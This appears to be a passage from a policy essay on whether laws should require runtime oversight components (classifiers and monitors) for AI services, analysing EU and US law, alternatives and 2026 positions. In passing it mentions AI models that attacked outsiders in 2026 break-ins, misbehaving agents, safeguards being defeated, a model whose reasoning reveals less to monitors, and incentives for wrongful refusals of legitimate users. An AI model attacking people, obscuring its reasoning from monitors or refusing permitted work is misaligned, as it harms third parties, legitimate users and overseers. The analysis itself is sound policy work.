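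His design could still count as a runtime oversight component if ordinary code on the device enforces the rules, but not if the model is merely told to follow them. A drafter can accommodate enforcement on the device by requiring a separate check before each consequential action without specifying where that check runs. An expiry date would force the legislature to revisit the law.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes himself as a sceptic who would rather apply existing laws within each industry. Discussing proposals to pause AI systems that improve themselves, he asks whether an agent that improves a training pipeline would count. Without an enforceable definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Runtime components are easier to define, since an inspector can establish whether a program stands between a model and its tools. But a law would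 face the same problem if it had to define the content that the program should stop.

Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A hypothetical component that costs $10 million a year to build, test and update would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent at one that earns $50 million. Gailmard and colleagues note that established companies may lobby for regulation to protect themselves from competitors, so their support for a rule is weak evidence that it serves the public. A revenue threshold would spare small companies, but users blocked elsewhere could still move to them. Requiring large developers to supply classifiers to the companies that host their models would reduce the hosts' costs without exempting them, although it wouldn't help a host whose models come from a developer abroad.

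Users switching to models the requirement doesn't cover would probably reduce its expected benefit more than any other problem critics raise, as the previous calculation assumed. This objection isn't decisive for abilities that open models don't yet have, though its advocates sometimes treat it as if it were.

Wrongful refusals affect people such as virologists and security researchers, whose questions look like an attacker's. A mandate could increase these refusals even if the classifier stayed the same. Suppose each missed case costs a company an expected $1 million in fines, while a wrongful refusal costs it ten cents in lost business. The company would then lose less money by refusing up to 10 million harmless requests than by missing one dangerous one. A limit on wrongful refusals, with a quick route to appeal and a trusted access programme, would counter this incentive. The limit should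 apply separately to medical and security users.

Finally, a government could use the same component for censorship. Once every answer passes through it, blocking another subject takes a new classifier and an order from the authorities. China's rules already cover both weapons and political content. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar case against upload filters during the debate over Europe's 2019 copyright directive. The largest AI companies already run such components, so a government that wanted to censor their models wouldn't need a safety law first. But a mandate would extend the components to companies that lack them, give officials the power to inspect them, and accustom the public to the state deciding which subjects the components detect. Fixing the list of subjects by statute would give some protection, and independent courts would probably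 give more.

### Does Europe's ban on general monitoring apply?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, could block a mandate for oversight components. Article 8, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, forbids any "general obligation to monitor the information" that providers of intermediary services transmit or store. It also forbids any general duty to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Recital 30, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, adds that such a duty must not arise in practice either, but allows monitoring obligations in specific cases.

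Article 8 protects only intermediaries, and the DSA has three kinds: a "mere conduit", such as an internet provider; a caching service; and a host, which stores information its users provide. Whether an AI service is any of these is now a legal question, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

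Since the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, OpenAI has a good claim to Article 8's protection when ChatGPT searches the web. Whether Article 8 covers the rest of the product is less certain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of search users in the EU at 159.1 million but note that most people mainly use the chat function, which doesn't necessarily search. They leave open whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately.

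Lawyers disagree about whether a chat service counts as hosting under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it does, because ChatGPT stores users' prompts and the customised versions of ChatGPT that they build. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three categories of intermediary service. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) explains that the fit is poor because intermediaries get special protection for handling other people's content without editorial control, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself and the user supplies only the prompt. Ershad (2026) proposes a new legal category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries", for such services.

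The position of the component may therefore decide the matter:

- **Before the model**, the component reads what users send. If the service stores those prompts at the users' request, Article 8 probably forbids a duty to check all of them for illegal activity.
- **After the model**, it reads text that the company's own system has produced. A duty to check this resembles a manufacturer's duty to inspect its goods, and Article 8 seems a poor fit.
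- **Inside the company**, in training or research, there is usually no outside user whose information the company transmits or stores, so Article 8 has little to protect.

An exchange classifier has to read the question and the answer together, so the legal distinction and the technical one pull in different directions.

The EU legislature could also change the rule, since Article 8 is ordinary legislation. It hasn't done so through the AI Act, which leaves the DSA's provisions on intermediary liability, including Article 8, unaffected. A member state acting alone couldn't override Article 8. Gosztonyi, Galewska and Školkay argue in *Challenges of Monitoring Obligations in the European Union’s Digital Services Act* that the DSA already gives member states vaguely worded exceptions, so the ban may be less firm than its text suggests.

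Under Article 7, an intermediary that voluntarily runs such a component to look for illegal content in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability merely for doing so.

### Compulsory filters before the EU court

Even a new EU law would have to respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court of Justice has applied to compulsory filters in several copyright cases.

SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians, asked a court to make the social network Netlog filter what its users stored. The system would have examined every user's files, indefinitely and at Netlog's expense. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-360/10* (2012) held that EU law ruled out such an order because it would have required general monitoring. The order also failed to strike a fair balance between copyright and three other rights: the company's freedom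 to conduct business, users' right to data protection, and the freedom to receive and impart information. The filter put that last freedom at risk because it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content.

Ten years later, in *Poland v Parliament* (2022), the same court upheld a law that in practice requires filters. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they have made their best efforts to prevent them. Poland argued that this forced platforms to censor in advance. The court agreed that platforms would often have to use automated filters and that this restricted expression, but found the safeguards sufficient:

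- The law prohibits measures that stop users from uploading lawful material.
- Copyright owners must first supply the information that identifies their works. A platform doesn't have to block anything that it could find unlawful only by assessing the content independently.
- Users can complain, and a person must review the decision.

The second safeguard would be hard for an AI component to meet. A copyright filter can compare an upload with a known song, but nobody can supply a complete list of dangerous answers, so a weapons classifier has to independently assess every exchange. In this respect, a component mandate would require more than the law that Poland challenged.

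However, the court was weighing freedom of expression against copyright. Preventing mass casualties is a much more important aim, and a court could reasonably accept more errors to achieve it. A mandate covering weapons and major cyberattacks, with appeals for people it wrongly refuses, would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge, but one covering all illegal content would closely resemble the order SABAM wanted.

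Both judgments concerned material that users upload for others to see, so they apply to AI output only by analogy. *SABAM v Netlog* could apply more directly to stored prompts if courts accept that ChatGPT hosts them.

### Reading and keeping private conversations

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies when an AI company processes personal data about people in the EU, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A law requiring the component would give companies a legal ground for reading these messages, but the GDPR requires such a law to be proportionate to its aim. Processing health data requires a stronger justification, such as a substantial public interest, and specific safeguards.

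A component that checks each message without storing it intrudes far less on users' privacy than one that keeps a searchable archive, but it cannot detect misuse that unfolds over weeks. Supporters of a mandate have to choose between a weaker component and a larger store of private conversations.

The court's decision in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) is a warning about the second choice. It struck down an EU directive that required telecoms companies to keep records, for six months to two years, of who had contacted whom. The directive covered practically everybody, including people with no link to serious crime. The case didn't involve AI, and the records didn't include the content of calls. A compulsory archive of whole conversations with AI models would reveal more, so it would need a much shorter retention period or a rule that companies keep only flagged exchanges. Keeping only flagged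 exchanges protects most users but prevents investigators from searching for attacks that the component missed.

### Speech and searches in American law

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so it doesn't prevent Anthropic from refusing any request. If a state ordered the refusal, a court would have to consider whether the blocked output is speech and, if so, whose speech it is.

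American courts have only begun to decide whether an AI model's output is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Justice Barrett, agreeing with the result, wondered whether this would hold if the platform left those decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case about a teenager's suicide declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company, Character Technologies, rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right may matter more than the model's status, because a person who asks about vaccines has a constitutional interest in the answer even if a model wrote it.

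If a model's output is protected speech, a mandated filter faces two difficulties. It singles out speech by subject, so the state must normally show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. It also stops the speech before anyone receives it, and American courts are especially suspicious of such "prior restraints".

Preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, so the argument would be about means. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it that way. A classifier can't reliably detect intent, so it blocks students as well as terrorists. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let a murder victim's family sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had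 conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, which no AI company would concede about a chemistry answer.

A duty to check an agent's tool calls is easier to defend constitutionally than a duty to check a model's answers. When a model transfers money or deletes a database, the law can treat this as conduct, even though the model did it by producing text.

Disclosure requirements may also violate the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this was probably true of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A requirement for AI companies to report error rates for biology might fare better in court, because those reports would be more factual and less politically loaded than reports on "hate speech".

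The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, may apply to mandatory oversight, an issue the AI debate has largely overlooked. The amendment normally doesn't apply when a company chooses to read its customers' messages, but if the law requires the company to read them, a court may treat the reading as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. It upheld the tests because they served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement.

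Congress requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but it specified in the statute that they don't have to monitor their users. A component mandate would require such monitoring. Its best legal defence would be the one that worked for drug and alcohol testing of railway workers, which was that the tests served safety rather than prosecution. That suggests keeping the component's routine findings away from the police. The defence becomes weaker the more automatically a law sends flagged conversations to prosecutors.

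| Rule or case | What it limits | Application to AI services |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 8 | General duties to monitor users' information | Direct for ChatGPT's search, disputed for chat, little or none for internal use |
| *SABAM v Netlog* | Court orders to filter everything users store | By analogy, or more directly for stored prompts |
| *Poland v Parliament* | Filters that block lawful uploads | By analogy |
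| GDPR | Unjustified or excessive use of personal data | Direct |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* | Blanket retention of communications records | By analogy |
| First Amendment | State restrictions on speech | Binds any US law, but the status of AI output is unsettled |
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches by the state | Binds any US law, but courts would have to decide whether the component's reading is a search |

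### Four alternatives

A legislature could leave runtime components to companies and use another tool, or combine one with a narrower duty.

| Alternative | When it acts | Main advantage over a component duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm | The company chooses the cheapest effective safeguard | Victims must prove the cause, and the company must be able to pay |
| Pre-release audits | Before customers use the model | Auditors can examine the model without reading customers' messages | They can't test attacks that nobody has invented |
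| Incident reporting | After an incident | It reveals dangers that nobody predicted | A company that doesn't look has nothing to report |
| Duties for a few severe harms | During use | Fewer wrongful refusals and less scope for censorship | Other harms remain uncovered |

Liability works best when harm is moderate and easy to trace. If an agent empties the shopkeeper's bank account, she can identify the company and a court can calculate her loss. Liability works badly for catastrophes. A host with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, whether its model helps to cause $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the host no more reason to prevent the larger harm than the smaller one.

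*Beyond Intermediaries* proposes that AI services accept the DSA's duties to manage risk and respond to notices of illegal content in return for a host's protection from liability for content they hadn't been told about. It is more specific about runtime measures than most legal writing, arguing that managing risk in the model alone leaves gaps and that a chatbot may also need output filters, warnings, or a way to interrupt the service when users seem likely to harm themselves. But this exchange would weaken the incentive that liability creates, so much would depend on how well regulators enforced the duties.

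Audits before release have the opposite timing problem. They can catch a fault before it harms anyone, but the results cover only the version and the attacks that the auditors tested. Tam reports in *United States* that the annual audits Illinois requires begin in 2028, and a year between audits is a long time for a component that needs repairs within days. Audits also require staff. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget in 2024 with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and warn that licensing and auditing may be unrealistic without more money.

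They favour incident reporting partly because it is cheaper. Hospitals, drug makers and airlines have used it for decades. They would require companies to report only narrowly defined, severe events and let anyone report lesser ones voluntarily, because a vague and broad duty would bring the regulator too many poor reports. They also think that many agencies already have suitable powers, such as recalling unsafe products, and mainly lack the information to use them.

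Fist and colleagues describe two federal bills. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, including those from internal use, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that are never released outside the company. The Australian review of the OpenAI break-in recommends time limits for reporting misbehaving agents, and the government has accepted its recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's announcement doesn't limit how authorities may use what companies disclose. Without such a limit, a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible.

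Reporting still depends on somebody noticing the incident, and a reporting duty on its own gives a company a slight incentive not to look. Requiring monitoring would close this gap, so the two policies are more complementary than competing.

A narrower mandate would still require the component but have it look for only a few severe harms. Fist and colleagues offer five criteria for low-regret policies on the automation of AI research. They don't apply them to runtime components, but the criteria fit this choice well. A narrow duty would target serious and irreversible harm, barely slow ordinary use, and have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated. It would also help cautious developers against careless ones. It would do less well on the last criterion, avoiding regulatory machinery that somebody is likely to misuse, although a short list in a statute is harder to misuse than a general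 power over content.

Narrowing the list of what a component must detect doesn't reduce how much it has to read. To find one question about nerve agents, it has to examine all the others, including those about debts and marriages. A narrow requirement therefore addresses the objections about refusals and censorship much better than the objection about surveillance.

### Positions taken in 2026

| Who | Position | Does it address runtime components? |
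|---|---|---|
| White House | Voluntary commitments by industry | No specific duty |
| Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week | Against regulation | No |
| OpenAI | Asked California to require monitoring in training and evaluation as well as after deployment | Yes, for monitoring |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, with court-ordered suspension in emergencies | Only the power to stop a model |
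| California's governor | State baseline standards, independent verification and emergency shutdown | Partly, through shutdown |
| Australian government | Mandatory security controls, evaluation and incident reports | Possibly, depending on the drafting |
| European civil society groups | Full enforcement of the AI Act | Not specifically |
| Signatories of a letter led by Nvidia | Support for open-weight models | No |

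President Trump described the voluntary safety pact he and technology executives celebrated in September as "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). The founders and investors who praised his approach in October were welcoming the absence of regulation in general, so their praise doesn't mean they oppose runtime components, which many of their companies may use.

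California's recommendations go further than any position in Washington. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The independent verifiers would need something to check, so the baseline standards could easily end up including a runtime oversight component. Australia's plan for "security controls across all stages of development and deployment" could also lead to such a requirement, since the phrase might cover monitoring a model's actions, though it might mean only protecting its weights from theft.

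Civil-liberties organisations don't all want less regulation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the AI Act. A representative of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, now co-chairs the forum that advises on the Act. Such groups can support enforcement and still oppose compulsory scanning of private conversations, which many of them have fought in other settings.

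Fist and colleagues describe the Nvidia-led letter as defending open models on grounds of open science. Its signatories could consistently accept a requirement for a runtime oversight component on commercial services while opposing any duty on people who publish weights. Tam, a lawyer who advises businesses, recommends restricting AI systems' permissions and preparing ways to suspend them. This advice concerns runtime oversight specifically, but it is meant for customers and is not a view on what the law should require.

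### The facts on which the sides differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to predictions that somebody could in principle check.

The case for requiring such components depends partly on what companies would do without a law. OpenAI and Anthropic extended their monitoring within weeks of the 2026 break-ins, which an opponent of mandates can fairly cite as evidence that concern for reputation makes companies act. A supporter will reply that both acted only after their models had attacked outsiders, and that the cost of defeating safeguards still varied more than a hundredfold between leading models in July. If the companies with the weakest safeguards caught up on their own over the next year, the case for a mandate would be much weaker.

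Opponents of a mandate tend to assume that a blocked user is a determined attacker who will quickly switch to an open model, while supporters tend to assume a less capable person who will give up. Both kinds of user exist, but nobody has measured their proportions, which probably differ between fraud, hacking and biology. Companies could learn something about this by studying what banned users had been attempting and whether open models could have helped them.

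The evidence on wrongful refusals has a similar gap. Published average rates are low, but they don't show how often particular groups, such as doctors or security researchers, are wrongly refused. A rate of one in a thousand for these users would greatly weaken the objection, while a rate of one in twenty would be a strong reason to set up the appeals process before imposing the mandate.

People also disagree about whether monitoring will keep working as models improve. Astra's written reasoning already reveals less than its predecessor's. If this continues, a law could require a component that no longer detects much. Yet a minimum standard of detection might slow the decline, because a developer couldn't lawfully deploy a model that its monitor couldn't follow. Which effect would be larger depends on whether developers can keep models monitorable without giving up too much, and they don't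 yet know.

People who fear censorship are predicting how governments will behave, and reasonable people will predict differently in Beijing, Brussels and Washington. Better measurements won't resolve every disagreement. Some people think it wrong for a company to read private conversations on the state's orders, even if software does the reading and deletes them at once, while others would accept that for a modest reduction in the risk of a catastrophe.
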